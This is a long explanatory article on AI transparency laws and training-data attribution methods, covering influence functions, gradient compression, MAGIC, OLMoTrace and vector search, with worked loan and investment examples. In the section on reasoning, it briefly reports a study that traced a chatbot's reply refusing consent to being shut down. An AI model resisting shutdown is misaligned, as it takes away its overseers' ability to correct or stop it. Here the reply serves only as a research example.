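# Transparency requirements for AI and the tracing of outputs to training data

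## What transparency rules ask for, and what it means to trace an output to training data

Transparency requirements for artificial intelligence are laws and technical standards that oblige organisations building or using AI systems to disclose information about those systems. Depending on the rule, they may have to disclose the reasons for a decision, a technical description of the system, or a summary of the data used to build it, or to label the text and pictures it produces. Training-data attribution is a family of techniques that link an AI system's output to particular items in the data its developers used to build it. Some developers now offer users such links as a form of transparency, so it matters whether any of the rules require them.

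### Models, parameters and training data

A model is a mathematical function that turns an input into an output. Its behaviour depends on a set of numbers called parameters, or weights. Developers start with more or less random values, run the model on examples whose right answers they know, and use an algorithm to shift the parameters slightly towards values that would have given better answers. They repeat this many times. This process is called training, and the examples are the training data. The US Copyright Office, quoted by the legal blog HHR Art Law (2025), similarly defines machine learning as a computer creating a statistical model using examples of inputs and expected outputs, along with a measure of how well the model performs.

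In the first of two example cases, a bank uses a model to score loan applications. The model was trained on records of past borrowers' income, debts, years in the job, and whether they repaid. Its output is a single number, the estimated chance that the applicant will default, and the bank refuses everyone above a cut-off. A woman applies and the bank refuses her.

In the second, a man asks a chatbot what to do with his savings. It replies with a paragraph advising him to put most of the money into a low-cost index fund, which holds all the shares in some market index. The chatbot runs on a large language model, which takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Software then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Ordinary writing supplies the training examples, since any passage contains both the input (the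 words so far) and the expected answer (the next word).

An engineer can't open either model and look up the examples behind a given output. A much simpler model shows why. Suppose the bank had 1,000 past borrowers, of whom 80 defaulted, and a model with one parameter, the overall default rate. Training sets that parameter to 0.08. This number doesn't identify any borrower, and a different 1,000 people with 80 defaulters among them would have produced the same one. Yet every borrower affected it. Removing one who defaulted and training again changes the parameter to 79/999, or about 0.0791. Removing one who repaid changes it to 80/999, or about 0.0801. Anyone with the records can calculate the effect of each one, but the parameter alone isn't enough to do so.

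The bank's real model might have a few dozen parameters, and an analyst may be able to interpret some of them. She might see, for instance, that existing debt counts heavily against an applicant, but the parameters would not show her which past borrowers' records led the model to treat debt that way.

Language models have the same problem on a far larger scale. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the origins of training data, lists 117 million parameters for OpenAI's GPT-1 (2018) and 1 trillion for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 (2025). FineWeb, a public collection of web text, holds up to 15 trillion tokens. Training tokens usually outnumber parameters by a wide margin. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) report training Steerling-8B, a language model they designed to be interpretable,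 on about 1.35 trillion tokens, or roughly 170 for each of its 8 billion parameters. Each passage shifts many parameters slightly, and later passages shift them again.

Some text does survive training. In *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) describe a model's weights as storing statistical relationships rather than database-like records. But those relationships can be strong enough that a user can extract a copyrighted work, or long stretches of it, nearly word for word. Researchers call this memorisation. Even then, one has to prompt the model until the passage appears, rather than read it directly from the parameters, and then compare it with the original to know that it is a copy.

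### Five questions, and who asks them

Different people need different information about the same system, and a fact that settles the matter for one person can be useless to another. The international standards body ISO (2025) has published a taxonomy of the items that stakeholders may want, and *Transparency towards Stakeholders*, an EU training text on data protection, groups legal disclosure duties by who receives the information. Asking who wants to know is therefore a good place to start. Most of the duties can be reduced to five questions.

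1. *Why was I refused?* The person affected by a decision asks this, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives her a right to information about the logic of automated decisions.
2. *How does this system work, and how does it fail?* The deployer (the business that uses the system) and the regulator ask this, and the EU AI Act has documentation rules for high-risk systems such as those for hiring or credit scoring.
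3. *What was it trained on?* The public asks this, and California's AB 2013 makes developers publish a summary.
4. *Was my work used?* An author, artist or other rights holder asks this, and a Californian bill, AB 412, would make developers answer.
5. *Was this made by AI?* A reader or viewer asks this, and the California AI Transparency Act, as CalMatters (2026) summarises it, regulates the disclosure of provenance data in AI-generated content.

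The fourth question is the only one paired with a bill that has not become law. CalMatters' *AB 412* page, part of the news organisation's tracker of state legislation, lists the bill as held in committee. Rights holders have instead been asking the question in court, and Lemley and Cooper count more than a hundred pending lawsuits asserting that generative AI infringes copyright.

The third and fourth questions are easy to confuse. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes an illustrator who wonders whether the chatbot Grok was trained on one of her drawings. A published summary may give her the name of a dataset and the period over which the company collected it. That answers "what was it trained on?" reasonably well but offers only a lead on "was my work used?", since AB 2013 does not expressly require a searchable list of works.

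Evans, Nance and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explain Yourself* that under both the GDPR and the AI Act, the organisation that uses a system to make a decision must explain that decision, even if another company developed the technology. A bank that bought its credit model must therefore explain the decisions it makes with it, though it may never have seen the training data.

### What "traceability" can mean

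"Traceability" means different things in different transparency documents. *Recital 27* of the EU AI Act describes transparency as including "appropriate traceability and explainability", but doesn't say what should be traced to what. In the Act's record-keeping provision, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, "traceability of the functioning" of a high-risk system means that the system automatically records events as it runs. Guidelines by an EU expert group, reproduced on PANELFIT's *Ethical and legal issues* page, say that for traceability, developers should document their datasets, how they gathered and labelled the data, and the algorithms they used. The OECD's *Accountability (Principle 1.5)* applies the term to "datasets, processes and decisions". Hohensinner and colleagues, writing for computer scientists, use it to mean the ability to link source data to a model's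 outputs.

So a vendor whose product links outputs to training documents can truthfully call it traceable, and a buyer who has just read Article 12 may reasonably think this means the product keeps event logs. To avoid this confusion, the table uses separate names for the two cases.

| Term | What it covers | The refused loan | The investment advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation logs | Events while the system runs | Time of the application, model version, score, name of the reviewer | Time of the request, model version, text returned |
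| Data provenance | Where a dataset came from, under what terms, and how its makers processed it | The bank's own files for certain years, minus incomplete records | Web crawls, licensed archives, filters |
| Content provenance | Which person or system made a piece of content | Hardly at issue, since the letter comes from the bank | A watermark or signed metadata identifying the chatbot |
| Source citation | A document the system received along with the question | A credit report that the bank looked up | A web page that the chatbot found and linked |
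| Training-data attribution | Particular training items with some link to this output | Records of past borrowers | Documents from the training data |

Source citation and training-data attribution look the most alike on a screen, because both can appear as a list of documents beneath an answer. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues, 2026) separates two ways data shape what a language model does. Training data determine the model's parameters, while input context is material the model receives when it answers, such as a page from a web search. A chatbot that searches the web can cite a page published this morning, months after its training ended, and that citation carries no information about the training data. If the same chatbot answers without searching, it has no page to cite, and only training-data attribution could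 connect the answer to a document.

Data provenance also differs from attribution in that it describes a whole dataset and exists before the model produces anything. A developer could keep perfect records of every source and licence and still not know which documents contributed to the paragraph on index funds. Attribution without provenance is harder to imagine, since nobody can link an output to a document without having kept the document, or at least an index of it.

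### Influence, similarity and matching text

Training-data attribution is itself three different things, and they support different claims.

The *influence* of a training example on an output is causal. It is how much the output would change if developers removed the example and retrained the model. The calculation with the 1,000 borrowers gave an exact influence. Nobody retrains a large language model once for every document in its training data, so researchers estimate influence instead.

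*Similarity retrieval* finds training items that resemble an output, without claiming that they caused it. *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025), a survey of the field, describes software that turns the training items and the new text into vectors (long lists of numbers that tend to be close together when texts have related content) and measures how similar they are. Because the vectors often come from inside the model itself, the result can be mistaken for a report on what the model drew upon. Madsen and colleagues state this limit of their own tool under the heading "Similarity not causation". The tool finds training data that the model represents in a similar way to its output, and they don't claim that this data influenced the output.

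*Text matching* finds word-for-word overlaps between an output and the training data. It is the easiest of the three to check, because anyone with access to both texts can compare them. But a match shows only that the texts agree. If the chatbot ends its advice with the standard warning that past performance does not guarantee future results, a search may well find the sentence in thousands of fund brochures, and no single brochure is the source.

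These links can point to quite different documents. Wührl and colleagues note that a text may resemble an output without the model having relied on it, and that the texts causal methods pick out may seem unrelated to the output. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) provides experimental support for the second point. The study tested, among other things, how well different methods could find passages that state a given fact, using a language model with 8 billion parameters. Classical keyword search did better than the best influence method. This may be partly because the test rewarded shared wording, but the researchers also found that passages that do not state a fact can influence the model's prediction of it. The influential passages and the passages that state the fact matched more closely as models improved, so the gap may be smaller in current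 systems.

When attribution methods disagree, the answer depends on which one is used. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) raises the possibility that someone acting in bad faith could try several methods and present the one that supports their preferred claim about whose data mattered. This is a good reason to ask which kind of link any trace shows.

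All three also differ from membership, which is whether a given work or record was in the training data. A novel can be in the training data and have no detectable effect on the advice about index funds or on most other things the chatbot writes.

### Tracing the loan and the advice

The refused applicant might demand that the bank trace its decision to the training data. An influence method would return the past borrowers whose removal from the data would have changed her score the most, perhaps a group of self-employed people who defaulted in one bad year. Similarity retrieval would return the past borrowers whose records look most like hers, whether or not they affected her score. Text matching barely applies to rows of figures, though the bank could search for a past borrower with identical figures. Whichever method the bank chose, she would receive a list of other people that leaves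 out her own income and debts, which she might be able to change.

For the investment advice, an influence method would look for training documents whose removal would have made the paragraph less probable. These might include articles on index funds, as well as advice columns on other subjects from which the model picked up the tone. Similarity retrieval would probably return personal-finance articles that make the same recommendation, and text matching would return the brochures with the standard warning. The man with the savings may find the articles worth reading. A financial journalist who suspects that the chatbot learned from her columns would search the same results for her name, but its absence would not show that the developer had left her work out of the training data.

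A trace is a list of training items that are related to one output in one particular way. The five questions are about a refusal, a system, a body of data, a single work, and the origin of a text. Which of them does such a list answer?

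## Estimating which training examples changed an output

A list of the training examples that influenced an output is useful only if it is accurate. Researchers can test its accuracy by experiment, because influence is a matter of cause and effect.

### Removing one example and training again

Statisticians call the experiment leave-one-out retraining. One trains a model on all the examples and records its loss on the output in question. The loss measures how far the model is from producing a given answer. For a language model, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to a text, so a lower loss means a more likely text. One then deletes a single example, retrains the model the same way and records the loss again. The difference between the two losses is the influence of that example on that output. If deleting an article raises the loss on the chatbot's paragraph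 about index funds, the article had been making the paragraph more likely.

A bank with 1,000 past borrowers and a small model could probably do this for every borrower in an afternoon, but it is impractical for a large language model. If the average document in Steerling-8B's training data had 1,000 tokens, there were about 1.35 billion documents. Measuring the influence of each would take another training run, with about as much computation as the original.

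### The influence function

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied influence functions, which statisticians had known since the 1970s, to modern machine learning. The method uses the finished model to estimate the result of leave-one-out retraining, so no retraining is needed.

The derivation uses the *gradient* of a loss, a list with one number per parameter, giving how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. It also uses the *Hessian*, a table with one row and one column per parameter, whose entries give how fast each number in the gradient changes as each parameter increases. If the training loss is a bowl with the trained parameters at the bottom, the gradient is the slope at any point (zero at the bottom) and the Hessian describes how steeply the sides curve up.

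Training looks for the parameters that minimise the average loss over n examples, so each example carries a weight of 1/n. Now give one example, z, a small extra weight ε. At the old bottom of the bowl the slopes of all the examples cancelled out. The extra weight adds a push of ε times the gradient of z's loss, written g(z), and the bottom moves to wherever the slope of the bowl balances that push. Moving the parameters by some shift changes the slope by the Hessian, H, times the shift. Solving for the shift gives

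shift in parameters ≈ −ε × H⁻¹ × g(z)

where H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian, the table that undoes multiplication by H. In a steep bowl a given push moves the parameters a short way, and in a shallow one it moves them far.

The loss on the output responds to this shift according to its own gradient, g(output), so one multiplies the two. Removing z means taking away its weight of 1/n, which makes ε equal to −1/n. The minus signs cancel, and the result is

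change in the output's loss ≈ 1/n × g(output) × H⁻¹ × g(z)

Koh and Liang interpret the inverse Hessian as measuring the "resistance" of the other training points. If hundreds of past borrowers resemble one another, removing one barely changes the parameters, because the rest keep them at nearly the same values. Removing a borrower unlike all the others changes the parameters far more. So does removing one whose outcome the model predicted badly, since a large error means a large gradient.

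### A worked example with three values

Suppose a model has one parameter, its prediction for every case, and the training values are 2, 4 and 9. If the loss is half the squared error, training sets the prediction to the mean, 5. For a test value of 6, the error is 1 and the loss is 0.5. Removing the 9 lowers the prediction to 3, which raises the test error to 3 and the loss to 4.5. The true influence of removing the 9 is therefore a 4.0 increase in the test loss.

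The formula uses the gradient of half the squared error, which is the prediction minus the value. This is 5 − 9 = −4 for the training value and 5 − 6 = −1 for the test value. The gradient rises by 1 whenever the prediction rises by 1, so the Hessian and its inverse are both 1. The estimate is 1/3 × (−1) × 1 × (−4), or 1.33. The same calculation works for the other two training values.

| Value removed | New mean | True change in loss | Formula's estimate |
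|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.5 | −0.375 | −1.00 |
| 4 | 5.5 | −0.375 | −0.33 |
| 9 | 3 | +4.0 | +1.33 |

The formula gives the correct sign for all three examples. The 9 helped with the test value, and the 2 and the 4 were harmful. But it estimates the sizes poorly, making the 2 look three times as harmful as the 4 when they are equally harmful.

The formula underestimates the effect of removing the 9 for two reasons. First, it uses the curvature of the whole bowl, including the third that comes from the 9. Without the 9 the bowl is shallower, so the mean moves by 2, not 1.33. Second, the formula assumes the test loss changes in a straight line. At a prediction of 5, that loss rises by 1 for each unit moved away from 6, so a move of 2 would add 2.0. But the loss rises faster as the prediction moves further from 6, and the true increase is 4.0.

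Both errors shrink when one example is a small part of the data. With 1,000 copies of each value, the mean is still 5, and removing a single 9 raises the test loss by 0.001335. The formula gives 0.001333, off by a tenth of a percent. But if all thousand 9s are removed, the estimates again add up to 1.33, while the actual increase is 4.0. Influence functions are accurate for small changes to a large dataset, so an accurate estimate for each document doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate for a publisher's whole archive.

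The method works well in practice too for simple models. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression (a standard model for turning weighted inputs into a probability) to recognise handwritten digits, and their estimates closely matched the changes they got by retraining the model. Many credit scorecards are logistic regressions, so a bank that uses one could tell the refused applicant quite accurately which past borrowers had moved her score.

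### Making the calculation affordable

The bowl describes logistic regression fairly well, but a language model is harder to analyze, first because of its size. The Hessian of a model with 8 billion parameters would have 64 quintillion entries, and the computation needed to invert it grows with the cube of the number of parameters. Koh and Liang avoid writing out the Hessian because they need only the product of H⁻¹ and the output's gradient, which is a single list of numbers. They approximate this product in many small steps, each requiring about as much computation as a gradient. This has to be done once per output. Comparing the result with the training data then requires one gradient for every example, which is easy for a thousand borrowers but takes a great deal of computation for a billion documents.

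Until 2023, the largest model anyone had analysed this way had 300 million parameters. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) analysed models with up to 52 billion in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. They replaced the Hessian with an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats each layer of the network separately and describes its curvature with two small tables, one for the numbers entering the layer and one for the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 16 million weights, so its block of the Hessian would have 256 trillion entries. The two tables have 32 million in total. To compute fewer training gradients, the researchers processed dozens of queries together and used a keyword filter to pick candidate passages. They could still search only a fraction of the training data, and warn that they probably missed passages more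 influential than the ones they show.

TRAK, which Park and colleagues published the same year, compresses the gradients by multiplying each one by a fixed table of random numbers. This turns a list of millions or billions of entries into a few hundred or thousand. The random projection roughly preserves the products between lists, which are all the influence formula needs. Compression also shrinks the table that must be inverted. A full gradient for an 8-billion-parameter model takes 16 gigabytes at two bytes per number. The lightest configuration tested in *Traceprop* (Nautival, 2026) keeps 2 kilobytes per example, so a billion documents would need about 2 terabytes.

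TrackStar, which Chang and colleagues introduced in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, also works with compressed gradients. It estimates the curvature from how those gradients vary together, and scales every gradient to the same length so that a few documents with huge gradients don't top every list. Because of this scaling, a TrackStar score measures how closely two gradients point in the same direction, rather than estimating how much the loss would change.

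All these methods go through the training data again after training. Nautival's tool instead saves compressed gradients during training, which calculates them anyway. This added 2.6% to the time needed to fine-tune a 1-billion-parameter model (train it further on a smaller dataset) and 11.3% for a 6.9-billion-parameter model. LogIX, an existing tool, added 10.7% and 27.0%.

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids approximating the Hessian. Training is a long series of small updates, each of which depends on the examples in one batch. MAGIC starts from the finished model and works backwards through these updates. At each one, it calculates how much a slightly different weight on each example in the batch would have changed the final output, then passes the sensitivity back to the previous update. The sum over all updates is the exact gradient of the output with respect to the weight of every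 training example, whether or not training reached a minimum of the loss. *GUILD* (2026), which applies MAGIC to robot-style learning from demonstrations, explains that the obvious way to do this would be to save the model after every update. MAGIC saves far fewer copies and recomputes the rest.

MAGIC needs a separate backward pass for each output, and each pass takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. Ilyas and Engstrom put TRAK and EK-FAC at 20 to 100 times slower than MAGIC when explaining a single output of a small image classifier. But TRAK and EK-FAC do most of their computation once and can then handle many outputs, whereas MAGIC's total compute grows with each output. If the three-to-five-fold ratio held for a language model that cost $10 million to train, tracing one paragraph of investment advice would cost $30 million to $50 million.

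### What the estimates mean in a neural network

A neural network's training loss has many minima, and developers usually stop training before reaching any of them. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) examines how this affects influence estimates. The researchers trained networks, deleted one random example at a time, retrained from scratch, and compared the results with the estimates. The estimates did not predict the effects of retraining. Rank correlation is 1 if two lists put items in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. Between the estimates and the retraining results, it was 0.01 for a small network that recognises handwritten digits and −0.06 for ResNet-20, a deeper image network.

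Bae and colleagues traced most of the mismatch to three differences between the formula and real retraining:

- The formula describes a short move from the finished model to a new minimum nearby, while retraining from scratch can end up in another valley.
- To make the Hessian invertible, researchers add a constant to it, which has the same effect as penalising any large move.
- If training stopped early, part of what changes on retraining is simply the effect of more training.

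The errors from the straight-line approximation and from the solver were much smaller, usually by a factor of ten or more.

They then defined a quantity that the formula estimates well, the proximal Bregman response function. To compute it, one starts from the finished model and makes it fit one example slightly worse, while penalising any change in its other predictions and any large shift in its parameters. Against this target, the rank correlations rose to 0.99 for the small network and 0.76 for ResNet-20. They concluded that influence functions accurately estimate a different quantity from the one people had assumed.

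That defence is fair if the purpose is to find examples that a developer should look at. It doesn't help the financial journalist who wants to know what the chatbot would have written had it never seen her columns, because her question is about retraining. Grosse and colleagues checked EK-FAC against the substitute target and acknowledge that they did not test how well the target captures what happens in training. For language models, the evidence since then has been mostly discouraging. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies, including Li and colleagues' *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models*, which found that influence estimates can correspond only weakly to the effect of removing or reweighting the data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, reports that influence functions in their original form perform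 poorly in practice.

### Scores against real retraining

The usual test of accuracy is the linear datamodeling score. Researchers draw a few hundred random subsets of the training data, each leaving out, say, 1% of the examples. They train a model on each subset and record its loss on one output. They then predict each loss by adding up the estimated influences of the examples left out. The score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses, averaged over many outputs. A score of 1 means the method ranks the subsets in the right order, though the predicted losses themselves may be wrong.

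Ilyas and Engstrom compared MAGIC with TRAK and EK-FAC on this test. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) later repeated the measurement for MAGIC with 300 retrained models per setting. They also tried to reduce MAGIC's computation by covering 500 outputs with 50 backward passes, each on a mixture of outputs. The table gives the scores with 1% of the data removed.

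| Model | Study | MAGIC, one pass per output | Cheaper alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 image classifier | Ilyas and Engstrom | 0.96 | 0.25 (best older method) |
| Gemma-2B language model, fine-tuning only | Ilyas and Engstrom | 0.97 | No better than chance (older methods) |
| ResNet-9 image classifier | Chen and colleagues | 0.91 | 0.34 (50 passes for 500 outputs) |
| Language model with 92 million parameters, fine-tuning only | Chen and colleagues | 0.995 | 0.39 (50 passes for 500 outputs) |

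MAGIC's high scores show that it is possible to predict the effect of training data on a neural network, which had long been in doubt. But neither language model in the table was traced back to its pretraining data, the trillions of tokens from which a chatbot gets most of what it knows. The 92-million-parameter model had 2,048 fine-tuning examples. The scores also fall as more data is removed, as in the example with the 9s. For the image classifier of Chen and colleagues, MAGIC's score fell from 0.91 to 0.78 when they removed 5% of the data instead of 1%. Reducing the computation also loses much of the accuracy, since even 100 passes for 500 outputs gave scores of only 0.45 and 0.55.

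The test is impractical for large models because it takes hundreds of training runs. Nautival could run it only on a very small language model, where both Traceprop and LogIX scored about 0.64. On a model with 160 million parameters, still tiny by current standards, no method's results were distinguishable from noise.

Some of that noise is inherent in training, which starts from random parameters and takes the examples in random order, so two runs on identical data produce different models. Suppose two such runs put the refused applicant's chance of default at 11% and 12%. If deleting one past borrower changes the estimate by a hundredth of a percentage point, retraining once won't reveal that effect. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) cites *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) for the finding that leave-one-out results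 are highly sensitive to this randomness. Distributional attribution, the alternative named in the second paper's title, estimates how an example shifts the whole distribution of models that training might produce.

Ilyas and Engstrom instead hold the randomness fixed. They retrain with the same starting parameters and the same order of examples, so that only the removed data can make a difference. This is why their scores can come so close to 1. It also means that the scores describe one particular model rather than the models that a training recipe tends to produce. Someone with a complaint about a particular chatbot presumably wants information about that model, which the ordinary version of the score cannot supply, as Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*. They also found that attribution scores computed on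 an untrained model were still informative on several tasks. A middling score is therefore weak evidence that a method has picked up what a given model learned, because some of that score must come from the data and the network's design alone.

### Facts, grammar and reasoning

People who look at a trace will mostly want to know where the model got something. To test whether a method can show this, researchers need facts whose source they know for certain. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, on documents about made-up functions that always return the same value, and then checked whether each method ranked the right documents at the top.

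TRAK recovered about 90% of the relevant documents when each fact appeared in only one, but fewer than 10% when each fact appeared in 50 differently worded documents. EK-FAC fell from 70% to 45%, and TrackStar and the remaining gradient methods did badly throughout. When the researchers added irrelevant documents phrased like the test question, TRAK's recall dropped to almost zero. Plain keyword search did well in all these conditions. These results are a problem for tracing the outputs of real chatbots, because any fact a chatbot reproduces reliably probably appears in many training documents.

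Yu and colleagues found two reasons for the failure. The standard score averages over every token in a document, although only a few of them express the fact. The usual gradient also shrinks as the model becomes more confident. If a model already gives the right token a probability of 99%, its gradient on that token is a hundredth of what it would be without this effect, so a thoroughly learned fact produces almost no gradient. Undoing the shrinkage and counting only the ten highest-scoring tokens raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

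The first correction also worked in a retraining test on a separate set of real facts. The researchers removed the top-ranked documents, retrained the model, and measured how much factual accuracy it lost. At the largest removal, the accuracy loss rose from 8% to 40% for TRAK with the first correction, and from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC with both corrections. These are among the best results of 2026 for the less compute-intensive methods. They cover only one-token answers, and the first experiment traced only facts that the model had learned in fine-tuning.

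Other benchmarks give conflicting results. Keyword search beat the influence methods in the TrackStar study, but Yu and colleagues report that it performs worse than they do on DATE-LM, a benchmark by Jiao and colleagues. The benchmarks differ in data, questions and tasks, so it is hard to tell which difference explains the conflict.

Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence methods on pretraining, using models small enough to train twice. They trained one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus minus every sentence with a certain property, such as a grammatical construction or a mention of both halves of a fact (Warsaw and Poland, for instance). If only the full model learned the item, it must have learned it from the removed sentences, and a good influence method should find them. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten top-ranked sentences had the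 right construction. For reflexives such as "himself", 30% did, though many of the others were related, as "the boy hurt his knee" is to "the boy hurt himself". For facts, at most 35% of the top-ranked sentences mentioned both halves, and 26% did for the model trained on Wikipedia.

With Wikipedia as the training data, 66% of the top-ranked sentences mentioned only one half of the fact, for example Paris but not France. About a fifth were fragments without a verb, like "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute these to scaling gradients to equal length, which gives extra weight to a single name in a very short text. But the result may partly reflect how models learn. Removing every sentence that named both halves of a fact lowered the Wikipedia model's accuracy on well-documented facts only from 20.5% to 17.3%, so it could still get many of them right, by knowledge or by good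 guessing, without a sentence that stated them.

Larger models show the same pattern. Ruis and colleagues (2024) applied EK-FAC to models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and Sindlinger and colleagues report that documents supporting a fact ranked among the 500 most influential in only 30 to 55% of cases. For reasoning questions such as simple arithmetic, Ruis and colleagues found that the influential documents seldom contained the answer. The same documents tended to influence the answers to many questions of one type because they demonstrated the method. A trace of a reasoned answer may therefore list worked examples about a different subject.

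Grosse and colleagues estimated which training passages most influenced a chatbot's reply that it did not consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top passages shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the reply but were about subjects like the appointment of Anglican bishops. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passages included a scene from a science-fiction novel in which a computer pleads with its crew to stay, and another about a man close to death in the desert. Neither passage states anything that the chatbot said. A passage can also state a fact in full and have almost no estimated influence, as happened when the key phrases appeared in reverse order.

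### When thousands of documents share the influence

Grosse and colleagues found that a few training passages influence an output much more than most do, but that the total influence is spread over a great many passages. Printing only the top-ranked passages under an answer would therefore leave out much of the influence, even if the ranking were perfect.

Each of the thousand 9s has the same influence on the prediction for the test value, so a list of the ten most influential training items would correctly consist of ten 9s. But removing those ten raises the test loss by 0.013, about a third of one percent of the 4.0 increase from removing all thousand.

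The chatbot's advice to buy an index fund probably depends on many documents. Thousands of articles recommend the same thing, and the model learned to write a helpful paragraph from thousands of other texts. If the developer deleted the ten documents at the top of the list and retrained the model, the chatbot would very likely give the same advice in slightly different words. A reader who sees ten titles under an answer will assume that the answer came from them. The developer could correct that impression by stating what share of the total influence the ten represent, but calculating it would require scoring the whole training set, and Grosse and colleagues scored only a fraction of theirs.

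## Finding training text that resembles an output

Searching training data for text that resembles an output takes far less computation than estimating which text influenced it, because most of the work is indexing, which engineers do once, in advance. A search can therefore cover the whole training set of a large language model in seconds. But a passage can resemble an output without having influenced it, and readers can't tell from the passages alone whether a list shows similar text or influential text.

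### Matching text word for word

OLMoTrace is a public tool from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory that releases its OLMo language models and the data it trained them on. The tool takes an answer from an OLMo chatbot and searches for phrases that also occur word for word in the model's 3.2 billion training documents (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, *OLMoTrace*, 2025). These documents contain 4.6 trillion tokens, too many to scan for each answer, so the tool uses an index called a suffix array.

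A suffix is the stretch of text from some position to the end. Suppose the entire training set were the seven words "buy a fund and hold a fund". It has seven suffixes, and the index puts them in alphabetical order:

1. a fund
2. a fund and hold a fund
3. and hold a fund
4. buy a fund and hold a fund
5. fund
6. fund and hold a fund
7. hold a fund

If the chatbot writes "a fund and sell", the phrase belongs alphabetically between entries 2 and 3. The suffix with the longest matching beginning must be one of those two neighbours, so the program only needs to compare the phrase with them. It finds that "a fund and" occurs in the training data but "a fund and sell" doesn't. The program can also find the right place in the list quickly by repeatedly halving the list, much as one looks up a word in a dictionary. Liu and colleagues split the training data into 12 parts, and about 40 halvings are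 enough for each.

OLMoTrace runs this search from every token in the answer and discards any match that lies inside a longer one. Matches can't run past the end of a sentence, or begin or end in the middle of a word. Many of the remaining phrases are too ordinary to be interesting, so the tool multiplies together the frequencies of each phrase's tokens in the training data and keeps the phrases with the lowest products, which tend to be long or to contain rare words. It keeps one phrase for every 20 tokens of the answer, or about 23 for an answer of average length.

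The tool then fetches up to ten documents for each phrase and ranks them all with BM25, a standard keyword-search formula. BM25 scores a document by the words it shares with a query, giving rare words more weight. The tool uses the user's question and the whole answer as the query. In a test on 98 conversations, finding the phrases and fetching the documents took 4.46 seconds on average.

The user sees the answer with the matching phrases highlighted, and brighter highlights mark phrases whose documents are more relevant. A panel beside the answer shows the documents, each with a short extract around the match. Clicking a phrase narrows the panel to the documents that contain it. Most web documents have a link to the original page.

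If the chatbot ended its investment advice with the standard warning about past performance, OLMoTrace would probably highlight the warning because it is a long sentence. When a phrase occurs in more than ten places, the tool picks ten at random. The man with the savings would see ten fund brochures out of thousands, and another random pick could show him ten different ones.

Liu and colleagues also checked whether the documents were on the right subject. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model whose ratings had mostly agreed with a human expert's, judged the top document relevant in 63% of the conversations. For the top five documents, the figure was 55%. The rest were about something else or too general, even though each contained a phrase from the answer.

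Under "Limitations", Liu and colleagues warn readers not to treat the documents OLMoTrace finds as causes of the output, or as evidence or citations for it. They recommend the tool for fact-checking, but they expect the user to open the matching page and judge whether it is reliable. In their example, the output includes the claim that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, and OLMoTrace finds the same words in a training document. They also describe overlapping text as likely to be influential, but they call this a heuristic and don't test it.

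### What word-for-word matching misses

A small change in wording can break a match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code after renaming the identifiers (the names programmers give to variables and functions), which doesn't change what the code does. OLMoTrace did better than a rival method on snippets of 7 tokens, which seldom contained a renamed identifier. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 percentage points lower than the rival, on a scale where a method gets 100% if it always ranks the true source first and 50% if it always ranks it second. The new names had split the longer snippets into short fragments that also occurred in many other programs.

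The matches may also be in parts of an answer that matter less to the reader. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace's method to moral judgements by a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. Of the tokens that matched training text, 86% were in the model's intermediate reasoning, 12% in its explanation and only about 1% in the decision itself. A small share is expected, since a decision is usually much shorter than the reasoning before it, but a reader trying to trace the decision would still have almost no matches to examine.

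### Searching by vector

Similarity retrieval can find a passage that makes the same point in other words. Steerling-8B, the language model that Guide Labs designed to be interpretable, comes with an index for searching its training data this way. Madsen and colleagues split the data into about 11 billion chunks, most of them a few sentences long. To label every chunk by topic, they used software that included Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, a small model that turns text into a vector of 1,024 numbers. They saved the vectors from this step and built the index from them.

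At full precision, each vector takes 4,096 bytes, so 11 billion of them would fill about 45 terabytes. The index shrinks each vector to 64 bytes by cutting it into pieces and replacing each piece with a reference to the closest entry in a table of typical pieces. It also sorts the vectors into groups, so a search examines only the groups nearest to the query. The finished index takes 808 gigabytes.

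To trace an answer, the software divides it into chunks and runs each one through Steerling-8B. It averages the model's internal state over all the tokens in the chunk into one vector. It can't compare this vector directly with those in the index, because a different model produced them and its numbers have different meanings. Madsen and colleagues therefore trained a small neural network, called a projection, to convert Steerling's vectors into the other model's. The software looks up the converted vector and returns the training chunks whose vectors point in the most similar direction.

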